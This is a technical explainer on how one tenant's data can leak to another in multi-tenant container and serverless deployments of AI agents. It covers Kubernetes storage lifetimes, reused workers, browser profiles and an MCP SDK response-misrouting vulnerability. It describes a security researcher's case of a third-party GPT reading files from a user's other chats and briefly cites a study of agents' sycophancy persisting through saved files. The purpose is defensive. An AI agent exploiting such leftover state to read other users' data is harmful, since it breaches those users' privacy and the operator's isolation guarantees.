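# Cross-session state leakage in multi-tenant container deployments of AI agents

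## What is leftover state, and when does it become a leak?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by using tools to run commands, read and write files, open web pages and query databases, often over many steps. Companies that offer agents to many customers often run them on shared machines. They commonly put each agent in a container and use Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines, to decide where each container runs. Eventually one customer's session ends and another customer's session begins on the same equipment. Leftover state is any data from the first session that still exists after it ends. It becomes a leak when a different customer can read it.

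The problem is older than containers. The National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide*, a US government guideline for evaluating secure computer systems, traces it to penetration tests between about 1969 and 1973. Testers found that systems typically did not clear a user's working memory, or "scratch space", at the end of a session, so the next user given that memory also got its contents. This often happened by accident, but a curious or malicious user could also request scratch space repeatedly and search it for data. Agent platforms allocate scratch space in much the same way, and an agent has many more places to store data.

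### Tenants, containers, pods and nodes

A tenant is a customer, user or organisation whose data the operator must keep from the others on the same system. A session is one tenant's continuous piece of work with an agent, from first request to end. Neither is a Kubernetes concept. According to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, the software has no built-in notion of tenants or end users, only features an operator can use to separate them. When a vendor runs software for many customers, the customers usually have no access to the cluster (the set of machines under one Kubernetes installation), so they can't directly check what ran earlier in the place where their agent runs now.

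A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and process list. Containers on the same machine share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, unless the operator adds a stronger runtime. Sharing a kernel makes the boundary between containers weaker than the one between virtual machines. A container starts from an image, a fixed template of files, and anything its processes write goes into a writable layer on top.

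A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. It consists of one or more containers that share a network address and can share storage. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as "not a process, but an environment for running container(s)". Most pods hold a single container, so people tend to use the two words interchangeably. This causes trouble because a container can stop and restart while its pod remains. For agents, one pod usually serves as the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs code.

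A node is the virtual or physical machine on which pods run (Kubernetes, *Nodes*). Its local storage holds the containers' writable layers, logs, images and some of their scratch volumes (Kubernetes, *Local ephemeral storage*). A file that an agent writes to /tmp is therefore normally stored on the node's disk, even though it is visible from only one container.

A volume is a directory or disk that Kubernetes mounts into a pod, and it can outlast the container. According to Kubernetes' *Volumes*, an emptyDir volume starts empty and lasts as long as its pod, while a persistent volume outlasts any one pod. A pod uses a persistent volume through a persistent volume claim (PVC), a separate object that can also outlast the pod.

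### What an agent session produces

An ordinary web request needs little state. The server reads the request, fetches some rows from a database, answers and forgets. Early uses of language models were similar. The Kubernetes project's announcement of Agent Sandbox, an extension for agents, describes them as calls that ran for perhaps 50 milliseconds and then terminated. Agents, by contrast, need a place to write and run code, may sit idle for hours between tasks, and have to resume where they stopped. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the documentation for Amazon's agent-hosting service, says that one session can keep its computing environment for up to eight hours and that each request builds on the context that earlier ones left. Customers are paying for that state, since someone who uploads a spreadsheet at ten expects to be able to ask about it at eleven.

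A session of this kind typically produces:

- the conversation: prompts, replies, tool results and the agent's own working notes
- variables in a running interpreter, such as a table that the agent has loaded into Python
- other live processes, including open shells, background servers and network connections
- files, both finished work and temporary ones
- installed packages and changed settings
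- credentials, such as passwords and cloud tokens, in environment variables, configuration files or shell history
- browser logins, in the form of cookies and saved profiles
- caches of downloads, search results and earlier answers.

An agent's state can be stored in several places. The conversation often sits in a controller outside the sandbox, while interpreter variables exist only in a process's memory. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a design for running more agents than a machine's memory can hold at once. Its controller tears down a sandbox between two actions only if the conversation is stored elsewhere, each action runs as a fresh process that has completely finished, and every file needed later is in a designated directory. If an agent depends on a background server, the controller keeps its sandbox running. The design is meant to save memory, not protect privacy, but it shows that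 an operator might keep a sandbox running because destroying it can destroy work in progress.

Cleanup can deliberately leave some state in place. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether an agent's habit of agreeing with its user persists through the files it saves. Between a first chat and a follow-up, the test environment removes conversation history, working notes, temporary tool results and caches, but keeps the saved files. It discards or restores all writable state before the next run. A commercial platform must also decide what to keep and what to delete, but its next run may belong to someone else.

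Suppose tenant A asks its agent to analyse sales. The agent writes a cloud token to a file in /tmp so that a command-line tool can log in. It loads a table of A's customers into a Python process's memory and saves the finished report to its workspace directory. Tenant A then closes the browser tab. A minute later, tenant B sends an unrelated request.

### Three conditions for a leak

B reads A's data only if the data survives A's session, the operator gives B the resource that holds it (a process, directory, volume or region of memory), and B or B's agent can read it.

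*SC-4*, a security control from the US standards body NIST, sets much the same conditions. It requires that information produced by earlier users not become available to current users who obtain a shared resource after it has been released. It does not cover components that only ever have one user, or remanence, meaning physical traces of data that the system has nominally deleted.

The operator can keep B from reading the token in /tmp in three ways. The first is to delete the file before B arrives, even if B then uses the same container. The second is to leave the file but never give the container to anyone else, as with a single-use sandbox, which serves one session and is then destroyed. The third is to leave the file on a machine that B also uses, provided that B's processes can't see it and don't have permission to open it. The *Object Reuse Guide* accepts an old version of this third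 approach for magnetic tape, in which the previous user's data stays on the tape but the system writes an end-of-file mark at the start and gives users no command that reads past it.

If the leftover file is encrypted and the only key disappears with A's session, B can't use the file in practice. But NIST counts encrypted representations of information as information, so an operator who relies on encryption alone may still not meet the control.

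Any one of these measures is enough for the token, but not for the other leftover state. Emptying /tmp doesn't remove the customer table from memory, and killing the Python process doesn't delete the report. Deletion also misses any location the operator forgets to list. The National Computer Security Center notes that system designers commonly forgot to clear processor registers that were new to the product or rarely used. A browser profile or a package cache is similarly easy to miss today. An operator who never reuses a sandbox needs no such list for its contents, but still has to account for volumes, because a new pod can mount an old one.

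The guide allows a system to clear storage either when one user releases it or when the next receives it. If the system clears it only when the next user receives it, old data may stay in the pool of free resources for a long time, and the system has to protect that pool until the data is cleared. The same concern applies to any operator who returns used sandboxes to a warm pool, a set of sandboxes started in advance so that new sessions don't have to wait.

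### Four events that people call "the end"

Whether A's data survives depends on what actually ended, and everyday speech runs four different events together.

First, the session closes because A logs out or stops typing. The operator's application handles this event. Kubernetes doesn't track sessions, so the container is unaffected unless the operator's code acts on it. Otherwise, the Python process keeps running with A's customer data in memory. Some platforms tie the machine's lifetime to the session's. AWS gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and documents that it terminates the machine and sanitises its memory after the session completes.

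AWS stops an idle session's microVM after 15 minutes by default, but the session remains valid, and the next request under the same session ID starts a new microVM. AWS leaves the operator to track which user owns which ID. If the operator's code mistakenly sends user B's request under user A's ID, B enters A's session. Cleanup at the end of a session can't prevent this, because A's session has not ended.

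A container restart clears more state. When a container crashes, the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages containers on each node, can start a replacement inside the same pod on the same node. The replacement gets fresh files from the image, so the token and the table are gone, but volumes remain. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* also describes a newer feature that restarts all of a pod's containers in place and recommends it where "a clean slate for all containers is necessary". But this restart also preserves every volume, including emptyDir volumes.

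Deleting the pod removes its containers and its emptyDir volumes. A replacement pod may have the same name, but it has a different unique ID and gets new emptyDir volumes. Persistent volumes remain, so if the new pod mounts the same persistent volume, A's report is still there.

Last, the operator or cloud provider may replace the node. If the new machine has a new disk, later pods cannot reach anything on the old local disk, but data stored elsewhere on the network survives. Rebooting the same machine or losing the connection to it does not count as replacement. When a node becomes unreachable, Kubernetes by default waits five minutes before it begins to evict the pods there, and a machine cut off from the network may keep running A's processes.

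The table below shows how these events affect the example, assuming /tmp is in the container's writable layer. It covers the workspace on both kinds of volume.

| What happened | Token in /tmp | Customer table in memory | Report on an emptyDir volume | Report on a persistent volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the session closed | Still there | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| The container restarted | Gone | Gone | Still there | Still there |
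| Kubernetes deleted the pod | Gone | Gone | Gone | Still there |
| A new node replaced the old one | Gone | Gone | Gone | Still there, if stored off the node |

Here, "gone" means that a new container cannot access the data through ordinary reads, though the data may not have been physically erased. But some operators mount an emptyDir volume at /tmp, and the token then survives a container restart like any other file on a volume.

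If A's session has closed but its container is still running, B may be assigned to that container and find everything A's agent had. Once the container is destroyed, B can find only data stored outside it. A complaint that "data persisted after the session ended" could describe either case, but the fixes have little in common. A running container needs to be cleaned internally or retired, whereas if the container was destroyed, the operator needs to check the volumes and the node.

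### Neighbouring problems

Three other problems expose one tenant's data to another. In a container escape, an attacker exploits a vulnerability to break out of a running sandbox and reach the host. Leftover state requires no break-out because the operator gives the next tenant a resource that still holds the data. In a timing side channel, an attacker infers another user's data from how quickly a shared system responds, without receiving the resource that holds it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in agents' tool connections, cites experiments that recovered large portions of other users' queries from a shared service with no explicit bug. An agent's long-term memory keeps data on purpose, so a leak through it means the system failed to control who could retrieve which data. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a legal agent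 that learns a sealed witness's identity on Monday and mentions it to an attorney from another case team on Friday.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists leftover state, which it calls "stale context reuse", among the ways one tenant's information can reach another. In its example, an agent's task fails during tool use, and the system retries it on a different worker that has not cleared its scratch-pad from an earlier session. The old contents then enter the new session's reasoning. All three conditions hold, and the agent picks up the data without the second tenant having to look for it. To detect such cases, Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest planting unique markers, called canaries, in one tenant's session and searching for them in the output of others.

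The example is hypothetical, and Zhang and colleagues describe no real incident behind it. It shows that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it occurs. Many agent benchmarks can't be used to measure that frequency either because, as Siu and colleagues point out, they reset the context between tasks, which removes the state that would leak.

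## What does Kubernetes erase when a container ends, and what stays on the node or in storage?

After a container stops, another tenant can read only the data the container left in the machine's memory, on the node's disk, on a volume or in a log. Linux manages the memory, and Kubernetes manages most of the rest by tying each kind of storage to the lifetime of an object, such as a container or a pod. Data tied to neither stays until someone deletes it or the disk that holds it is gone.

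### Memory

When a process ends, the Linux kernel takes back its memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 KiB each, and later gives them to other processes. By default it doesn't clear a page at release, but it does clear the page before the next process can read it. According to the Linux man-pages' *mmap(2)*, which documents the call programs use to request memory, new memory with no file behind it is "initialized to zero". If tenant A's Python process held a customer table and then exited, tenant B's process may get the same physical pages but will find only zeros in them.

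A program can use the MAP_UNINITIALIZED flag to request memory that the kernel hasn't cleared. The flag has no effect unless the kernel was built with a matching option, which is normally enabled only for embedded devices, where one party controls everything in memory.

The kernel zeroes memory before giving it to a process, but not when the process frees a block internally and then reuses it. The zeroing therefore doesn't protect tenants when one worker serves them in turn without exiting. It doesn't extend to GPUs either. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) recovered data that earlier programs had left in GPU memory.

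Freed pages keep their old contents until the kernel reuses them, which can take a long time on a lightly loaded node. The boot option init_on_alloc makes the kernel zero memory whenever it allocates it, including memory for its own use, while init_on_free makes it zero memory as soon as the owner releases it. The *Object Reuse Guide* allowed a system to clear storage at either of these moments.

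B can't read A's table through an ordinary memory request even with both options off. The first option, init_on_alloc, helps if a kernel bug copies an uncleared kernel buffer to a program, since that buffer might hold some of A's files or network traffic. The second, init_on_free, helps against someone who can read the machine's physical memory. According to the kernel's help text, *Enable heap memory zeroing on free by default*, it prevents the recovery of freed data by live forensics or cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what its memory chips still hold.

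In tests reported with the Linux memory-management (mm) patch that introduced both options, compiling the kernel took 8.38% longer with init_on_free, while the difference with init_on_alloc was within measurement error. The help text lists the usual slowdown from init_on_free as 3–5%. Clearing memory at release is slower than clearing it at allocation because the kernel has to touch memory that is often no longer in the processor's cache.

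The kernel options init_on_alloc and init_on_free are off unless a distribution or administrator turns them on. Kees Cook, a kernel developer, noted that Ubuntu, Arch and Debian appeared to ship with init_on_alloc enabled (Cook (2020), in *init_on_alloc/init_on_free boot options*). A later patch added init_on_free to the kernel's optional hardening configuration (Cook (2025), in *configs/hardening*). An operator who wants freed memory wiped at once needs to check that init_on_free is enabled on each node.

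### Swap, core dumps and privileged readers

When memory runs short, the kernel moves pages of a running process's memory to disk space called swap. When the process exits, the kernel marks its swap space as free but normally doesn't overwrite it. B's container can't read the swap device without special privileges, so the leftover data is not yet a leak.

By default, the kubelet doesn't start on a Linux node that has swap turned on. An administrator can override this, and even then pods get no swap unless the administrator also selects a mode called LimitedSwap. Kubernetes' *Swap memory management* gives the limit for each eligible container:

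(container's memory request ÷ node's total memory) × swap available to pods

A container that requests 4 GiB on a 64 GiB node with 16 GiB of swap for pods could therefore have up to 1 GiB of its memory on disk. Only pods in the "Burstable" class, roughly those that may use more than they request, can use swap. An operator can prevent a container in such a pod from swapping by setting its memory request equal to its limit.

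Swap also affects tmpfs, a filesystem that Linux keeps in memory. Kubernetes uses tmpfs to mount Secrets, its objects for passwords and tokens. The Kubernetes documentation on volumes states that Secret volumes are never written to non-volatile storage, but Kubernetes' *Security For Linux Nodes* (2025) adds that their contents can reach the disk if swap is on and the kernel is older. Linux has officially supported a "noswap" option for tmpfs, which prevents this, since version 6.3. If a node's kernel lacks the option, the kubelet logs a warning and continues running, and the administrator is responsible for encrypting the swap space.

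A core dump is a copy of a crashed process's memory, saved for debugging. A single kernel setting determines where a node's dumps go. If it names a plain file, the kernel writes the dump to the crashed process's working directory, if the process's limit on dump size allows it. If it names a program, the kernel passes the dump to that program, which runs on the host and often saves the dump to the node's disk. In the first case, a Python process that crashes in its workspace can leave A's whole customer table in a dump file there, on a volume that may last much longer than the process's memory.

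Programs with enough privilege on the host can bypass the container's boundaries. According to a mailing-list reply archived by Postgres Pro, a debugger-like process can examine the memory of a running or just-terminated process, but not pages that the process has already released. The reply also says that the main Linux distributions have long blocked raw memory access by default, even for root. Someone who can load code into the kernel could still bypass that block. A tenant's agent should have none of these powers. The sample configurations in Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* require the agent to run as a non-root user with every special kernel privilege removed.

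### Temporary files

Files in a container's writable layer can remain on the node's disk for a time after the container restarts. According to Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture*, the kubelet by default keeps one terminated container, with its logs, after a restart. That container's writable layer also stays on the node, including anything in /tmp. The replacement container can't access these files, but an administrator on the node can.

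The kubelet checks every minute for unused containers to remove. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* lists three limits that control what the kubelet removes: a minimum age, a maximum number of dead containers per pod and an overall maximum. TechTarget's *Configure Kubernetes garbage collection to get rid of waste* gives the defaults as no minimum age, one old instance per container and no overall maximum. Once someone deletes a pod, the kubelet removes its dead containers as soon as they pass the minimum age.

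An emptyDir volume survives a container crash but not pod deletion because its directory belongs to the pod. The kubelet creates the directory, usually under /var/lib/kubelet, when Kubernetes assigns the pod to a node, and deletes it when the pod leaves the node. It mounts the directory into each container configured to use it, including replacement containers. This is intentional, and the Kubernetes documentation suggests using emptyDir to save checkpoints of a long computation in case of a crash.

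If an operator sets an emptyDir volume's medium to "Memory", Kubernetes uses tmpfs for it. Files in the volume remain after the process that wrote them exits, because the mount belongs to the pod and lasts as long as a disk-backed one. The main difference comes when the machine reboots. According to an older edition of the Kubernetes documentation, a reboot clears tmpfs, while files on disk can still be there when the pod starts again.

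Another tmpfs, /dev/shm, is easier to overlook because the operator doesn't have to request it. Programs such as Chromium, a browser that many agents control, use it to pass large amounts of data between processes. Two common container runtimes, containerd and CRI-O, create one /dev/shm for each pod and mount it into all the pod's containers, so its files survive a container restart and disappear with the pod.

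If a pod uses the hostIPC setting, it joins the node's inter-process communication (IPC) namespace, and the runtime mounts the node's /dev/shm instead of a private one. Files there outlast the pod, and any later pod on the node with the same setting can see them. File permissions may not stop B's agent from opening files that A's agent left there. Every sample sandbox in Google Cloud's guide runs as user ID 1000, and if both agents do too, Linux treats them as the same user.

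A hostPath volume mounts a directory from the node into the pod, and the files remain after the pod has gone. Its DirectoryOrCreate mode makes an empty directory if none exists and otherwise mounts whatever is there. A tenant who starts with an empty workspace can therefore leave files that the next tenant on the node receives. The leak appears only when Kubernetes places both pods on the same node, so a test on a large cluster could easily miss it.

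Some operators give each pod its own subdirectory, named after the pod, and Kubernetes has a documented setting that does this automatically. These subdirectories keep tenants apart only if pod names are never reused, and a replacement pod can have the same name as its predecessor. The Kubernetes documentation advises operators to avoid hostPath when possible, and the Kubernetes baseline security profile for pods forbids both hostPath and hostIPC.

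Deleting a file removes its name and marks its disk blocks as free, but the old bytes stay in those blocks until the filesystem reuses them. B can't recover them by creating a large file and reading it, because the filesystem returns zeros for any part of a file that nobody has written. B would need access to the disk beneath the filesystem, which most pods don't have. However, Kubernetes can also give a pod a volume as a raw block device, with no filesystem on it. A tenant who receives a reused device this way can read every block that the last cleanup did not overwrite.

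### Persistent volumes

Google Cloud's guide uses an agent to show how persistent storage outlasts a pod. The user creates the persistent volume claim pvc-agent-1, starts a sandbox that mounts it at /workspace, writes a file there and deletes the sandbox. A new sandbox that mounts the same claim can read the file. The guide presents this as a way for an agent to resume its work. If the operator's code derives the claim's name from a value that customers share, such as a slot number, the same steps give one customer's files to another.

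The guide also shows how to tie the storage to the sandbox. If the sandbox's definition contains a template for the claim, deleting the sandbox destroys the volume as well. A snapshot of the volume is a separate object in either case, so the operator has to delete it separately. (Some snapshots of virtual machines hold memory too.)

Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* defines ReadWriteOnce as limiting a volume to one node, where several pods can still use it. Only the ReadWriteOncePod mode limits a volume to a single pod. Google Cloud, however, describes its ReadWriteOnce volumes as giving one agent sole read and write access. An operator who relies on ReadWriteOnce for this exclusivity also needs to make sure that no other tenant's pod references the same volume claim.

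When someone deletes the claim, Kubernetes first waits until no pod is using it. What happens next depends on the volume's reclaim policy.

Under the Delete reclaim policy, Kubernetes removes the volume and the underlying storage, such as a cloud disk. This is the default for volumes that Kubernetes creates on demand, and the next claim gets a new volume. The storage provider decides whether to physically erase the old disk.

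Under the Retain policy, the volume and its data stay. Kubernetes marks the volume "Released" and doesn't make it available to new claims, because the previous owner's data is still on it. To reuse the storage, an administrator is supposed to delete the volume object, clean the data by hand, which Kubernetes doesn't check, and then define a new volume that points to the same storage.

The third policy, Recycle, deletes the files and offers the volume to new claims. Kubernetes has deprecated it, and in version 1.36 only nfs (network file share) and hostPath volumes support it. The documentation describes the cleanup as "rm -rf /thevolume/*". In an ordinary shell, that command skips files whose names begin with a dot, which include shell histories and many credential files. The documentation's sample cleanup pod adds patterns to catch them, then checks that the directory is empty. An operator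 who copies only the quoted command into a cleanup script could leave A's most sensitive files behind. Even the sample pod deletes files without overwriting them.

#### How a retained volume reaches another tenant

The claimRef field of a Released volume still refers to the claim that last used it. If an administrator deletes that field, Kubernetes changes the volume's status to "Available". The documentation uses this step to recover from a failed attempt to enlarge a volume. The administrator sets the volume's reclaim policy to Retain, deletes the claim, clears claimRef and creates a smaller claim for the same volume. This procedure keeps the data intentionally, because the volume goes back to the same owner.

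An administrator who is short of storage could use the same step to reuse old volumes. Clearing the field doesn't erase the volume's data. Kubernetes then looks for a claim that matches the volume's storage class, access mode and size, though the volume may be larger than the claim requests. Claims belong to a namespace, which operators often use to separate tenants, but volumes don't, so a claim in B's namespace can take a volume that A used. When B's pod starts, Kubernetes creates a filesystem only if the device is empty. Because A's filesystem is already there, Kubernetes mounts it with A's files in place.

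The leak in this sequence occurs even though each command works as documented. The administrator can avoid it by wiping the disk first or by filling in claimRef with the name of A's new claim, which reserves the volume for A.

Forgotten claims are another source of old data. Kubernetes 1.36 includes an experimental feature, off by default, that marks claims no active pod is using and records when they became unused. An operator could use it to find workspaces unused for more than 30 days.

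#### Local disks

Local volumes, which use a disk or directory attached to one node, need more care than cloud disks because the operator usually wants to keep the hardware. Kubernetes leaves their cleanup to the user unless the operator runs a separate program, the local static provisioner. After a claim ends, this program cleans the volume before offering it again. If the volume has a filesystem, the program deletes the files. If it is a raw block device, the program runs a cleaning command that the administrator can choose, from removing the marks that identify a filesystem to overwriting the whole device. Removing only the marks leaves most of the old contents in place, so it isn't enough if the next tenant also gets the raw device.

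### Logs and caches

Whatever a container prints to standard output or standard error goes into a log file on the node, by default under /var/log/pods. Agents often print a lot, including prompts, commands and tool output. The kubelet starts a new file when the current one reaches 10 MiB and keeps at most five, so a container can leave about 50 MiB of text. After a restart, anyone with permission to read the pod's logs can also read the previous container's logs. If Kubernetes evicts the pod from the node, it also deletes the logs.

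By then there is often a second copy, because many operators run a logging program on every node that reads these files and sends them to a central store. The Kubernetes documentation recommends giving that store a lifecycle independent of nodes, pods and containers, because operators need logs most after a crash. Deleting A's pod therefore leaves A's text in the central store. B can read it only if the store's access rules are too broad, for example if a customer-facing log viewer doesn't filter by tenant.

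The node also caches container images. The kubelet checks for unused images every five minutes but deletes them only when disk use passes a threshold or an image exceeds a maximum age set by the administrator. Restarting the kubelet resets the tracked age of each image. Cached images can leak a tenant's state only if the operator builds them from that tenant's work, for example by saving an agent's installed packages and settings as a new image. Another pod on the node that specifies the image can then start from the cached copy. In a typical agent service, the operator's code selects the image, so such a leak would require a mistake in that code.

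Shared package caches are a more likely problem. An operator may mount one cache directory into every sandbox, through hostPath or a network volume, to avoid downloading the same libraries for each session. If A's agent can write to the cache, B's agent can read what A downloaded, including private packages.

### What survives each event

The table covers data that a new container could read normally if the operator connected it to the same place. "Node replaced" means a new machine with a new disk.

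| Where the data is | Container restarts | Pod deleted | Node replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process memory | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Writable layer, including /tmp | Gone from view, but a copy may stay on the node until cleanup | Gone after cleanup | Gone |
| emptyDir, on disk or in memory | Still there | Gone | Gone |
| /dev/shm, private to the pod | Still there | Gone | Gone |
| /dev/shm with hostIPC | Still there | Still there | Gone |
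| hostPath | Still there | Still there | Gone |
| Local persistent volume | Still there | Still there | Gone, unless someone moves the disk |
| Network persistent volume | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| Log file on the node | Previous log still there | Gone | Gone |
| Central log store | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| Cached image | Still there | Still there | Gone |

The table omits swap space and core dumps on the host's disk because a normal container can't read them. They can outlast the pod but are lost when the disk is destroyed. Deleting a persistent volume's claim is a separate event, and its effect depends on the volume's reclaim policy.

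Tenant A's session from the first section left a cloud token in /tmp, a customer table in a Python process and a report in the workspace. Suppose the workspace is on a network persistent volume, and the Python process crashes and terminates the container.

The replacement container has no token in /tmp, but the stopped container's copy stays on the node's disk for a while. Deleting the pod removes that copy. If the command-line tool printed the token while logging in, the token is still in the central log store, and A needs to revoke it to make it harmless.

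The customer table is no longer in any memory that B can read. But if the node writes core dumps to the working directory, the crash may have saved the table in a file next to the report. Both files then remain after the pod is deleted and the node is replaced.

Tenant A's report and the core dump stay on the volume at least until someone deletes the claim. If the volume's reclaim policy is Delete, Kubernetes then removes the volume and its disk, and tenant B's next claim gets a new one. If the policy is Retain, the volume becomes Released and keeps its files, but B can't claim it yet. If an administrator who needs space clears the claim reference months later without wiping the disk, a new claim from B can match the volume. Kubernetes then mounts it, and B's agent finds A's report and the core dump when it lists its workspace.

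## How does a worker that is never destroyed pass one tenant's data to the next?

Linux and Kubernetes clean up only when something ends, such as a process or a pod. Starting a new process or pod takes time, so many services deliberately keep one worker running and send it the next tenant's request once it has finished the last. A worker here is any long-running process, or the pod around it, that serves more than one session. Because the worker doesn't end between tenants, everything in it stays unless the operator's own code removes it.

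This is probably the commonest route for a leak, because it takes no unusual storage settings and no administrator's mistake. A few lines of ordinary code are enough:

```
table = None                 # runs once, when the worker starts

function handle(request):
    if request has an upload:
        table = load(request.upload)          # changes the shared variable
        write request.token to /tmp/token
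    return run_agent(request.question, table, "/tmp/token")

handle(request_from_A)       # uploads a customer list and a cloud token
handle(request_from_B)       # asks a question, uploads nothing
```

Tenant A's request fills `table` and writes the token file. Tenant B's request has no upload, so the worker skips the indented block and passes A's customer list and the path to A's token to B's agent. If B asks how many customers are on file, the agent answers with the number of A's customers. A developer won't see the bug when testing with one tenant, or with several tenants who all upload a file, because each upload overwrites the one before.

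Data can also move from the later tenant to the earlier one if the worker handles several requests at once. Suppose the agent reads `table` only after waiting for a reply from the language model. If B uploads a file during that wait, A's agent resumes with B's table.

Cloudflare runs customers' code in isolates, lightweight compartments that share a process, and reuses each isolate for many requests. Cloudflare's *New Best Practices guide for Workers* (2026) warns that keeping one request's data in module-level variables, like `table` above, causes leaks between requests. *Workers Best Practices* recommends passing such data through function arguments, which disappear when the call returns. That would fix `table`, but the token file would still have to be deleted separately.

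### Code interpreters

A code interpreter lets an agent run code, usually Python, in a process that stays open between steps. Variables stay in memory, so the agent can load a table in one step and plot it in the next.

According to OpenAI's documentation, a code interpreter container keeps its files and Python objects until it has gone unused for 20 minutes, when it expires and they are lost. A company that builds a product on this tool has to give each of its customers a separate container. If its code sends a second customer to the same container before it expires, that customer's agent can read whatever the first customer left there.

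OpenAI once drew this boundary too widely in its own product. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security research blog post, describes how each ChatGPT user had a separate container, but every GPT that the user opened shared it. (GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that other people can publish.) The blog's author uploaded a file in an ordinary chat, then asked a third-party GPT to list the directory /mnt/data. The GPT found the file and could also overwrite it.

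The maker of a malicious GPT could have used the shared directory to steal files from a user's other conversations, though no user could read another user's files this way. The sharing also exposed GPT makers' private reference files, because the interpreter copied them into the same directory. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024, about six months after the first report.

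The same post mentions that the command `%reset -f` had seemed for a while to force a fresh start. The command comes from IPython, an interactive Python shell, and does not clear everything. According to IPython's *Module*, the reference page for such commands, `%reset` removes the names that the user defined. A "soft" reset leaves the command history and may leave references to old objects. Soft or not, a reset unloads imported modules only if the user adds the `--aggressive` option, which can have unintended consequences.

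Some libraries store a login key in a module-level variable. If tenant A's agent sets that key, tenant B's agent can import the same library and find it already logged in as A.

`%reset` also leaves files and other processes in place. If A's agent started a small web server on port 8000 to preview a sales dashboard, the server keeps running after the reset, and B's agent can open the dashboard from inside the container. A leftover process can also expose B's data to A. If A's agent left a script running that backs up new workspace files to A's cloud storage, the script will upload B's files as well.

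### Browsers

Chromium keeps its state in a profile directory, which Chromium's *User Data Directory* describes as holding history, bookmarks, cookies and other local data. Cookies are the most sensitive part, because websites often use them to recognise a person who has already logged in. If B's agent opens the same site with A's cookie, it can get into A's account without a password, read A's messages and send messages as A.

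Some browser tools for agents keep this state by default. Playwright, a widely used program for controlling browsers from code, has a version that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Playwright's *Profile & State*, the MCP version preserves logins, cookies and local storage (data that websites save in the browser) between sessions. It names each profile after the browser type and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the client's workspace path, so different projects get different profiles.

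That works well for one developer with several projects. In a shared worker, however, every tenant's session may start in a directory called /workspace. The path and its hash are then the same each time, so B's browser opens with A's profile. Playwright locks a profile only while a browser is using it, so two tenants can't use it at once but can still use it one after the other.

An operator can pass the option `--isolated`, which starts each session with no saved state and writes nothing to disk. Playwright's separate command-line tool by default keeps cookies only in memory until the browser closes. This protects B only if the operator closes the browser between tenants. Other frameworks leave the choice to the developer. Stagehand, also for browser agents, can use a profile directory that the developer names. According to Stagehand's *User data*, the directory remains after the browser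 shuts down.

An operator can separate sessions with less overhead than restarting the browser by opening a new browser context for each one. Playwright's *Isolation* describes these contexts, which resemble incognito windows and have their own cookies and storage even within one running browser. But a context covers only what is in the browser. If A's agent saved its login state to a file so that it could resume later, that file remains on disk.

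### Serverless functions

A serverless function is code that a cloud provider runs on request, on machines that the provider starts and stops. The large providers document that a call may not start with a clean state.

On AWS Lambda, each function runs in an execution environment, which AWS freezes after a call and may thaw for the next. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, objects declared outside the main function then keep their values, files in /tmp (which can hold up to 10,240 MB) stay in place, and unfinished background processes resume. AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* adds that a single process handles the successive calls.

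When a function crashes or times out, AWS restarts the language runtime, which removes the variables but doesn't empty /tmp. In the earlier example, A's customer list would disappear, but A's token would remain.

Google Cloud's *Functions best practices* describes much the same behaviour for Cloud Run functions. Google often recycles an environment, temporary files "sometimes persist between invocations", and unfinished background work resumes during the next call. PHP is an exception in that its variables don't survive between calls, so Google's PHP sample caches a value in a temporary file, which can survive.

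Both companies also encourage programmers to use this persistence by keeping database connections and other objects that are slow to create in global variables, so that later calls run faster. AWS also advises against storing user data in the environment, because the data could leak between calls. A programmer can follow both recommendations, but only by correctly deciding whether each variable and file belongs to the function or to one customer.

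AWS never reuses an environment for a different function or a different version of the same function. The people at risk are therefore the customers of a company that serves them all through one function. By default, AWS's standard functions, now called Event Functions, run simultaneous requests in separate environments, but requests that run one after another can share one. An AWS FAQ therefore overstates the isolation when it says that these functions isolate "each request in its own environment".

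Whether B gets A's environment depends on traffic, and AWS shuts environments down every few hours anyway, so this kind of leak may appear in production but not in a short test.

### CVE-2026-25536: answers sent to the wrong client

In February 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript software kit disclosed that the kit could send one client's data to another. OSV's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10.

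GitHub's advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes two faults that arise when a developer shares one object among clients instead of creating a new one for each. Such sharing is most common in "stateless" servers, which treat every request as independent and keep no session.

One fault concerns the transport, the object that carries messages between a client and the server. Each request has a number, and the transport keeps a table of which connection is waiting for the answer to which number. The standard client counts up from 0, so two clients will often use the same number. With a shared transport, the failure goes as follows:

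1. Tenant A's client sends request 5, and the transport notes that answer 5 belongs on A's connection.
2. While A's tool is still running, tenant B's client sends its own request 5. The transport overwrites the note with B's connection.
3. A's tool finishes, and the transport sends A's result to B.

B's client is waiting for an answer numbered 5, so the message looks valid. This affects every type of request, including tool calls and file reads.

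The other fault is in the server object, which holds the tools and a single reference to the transport in use. When a second client connects through a new transport, the kit silently replaces that reference. Progress reports from A's tool can then go to B, as can the tool's requests for the client's language model to write something or for the user to provide information. These messages leak only if B's transport has an open request with the same number as A's; otherwise, the kit raises an error. Notifications that don't belong to any request always go to whichever client connected last.

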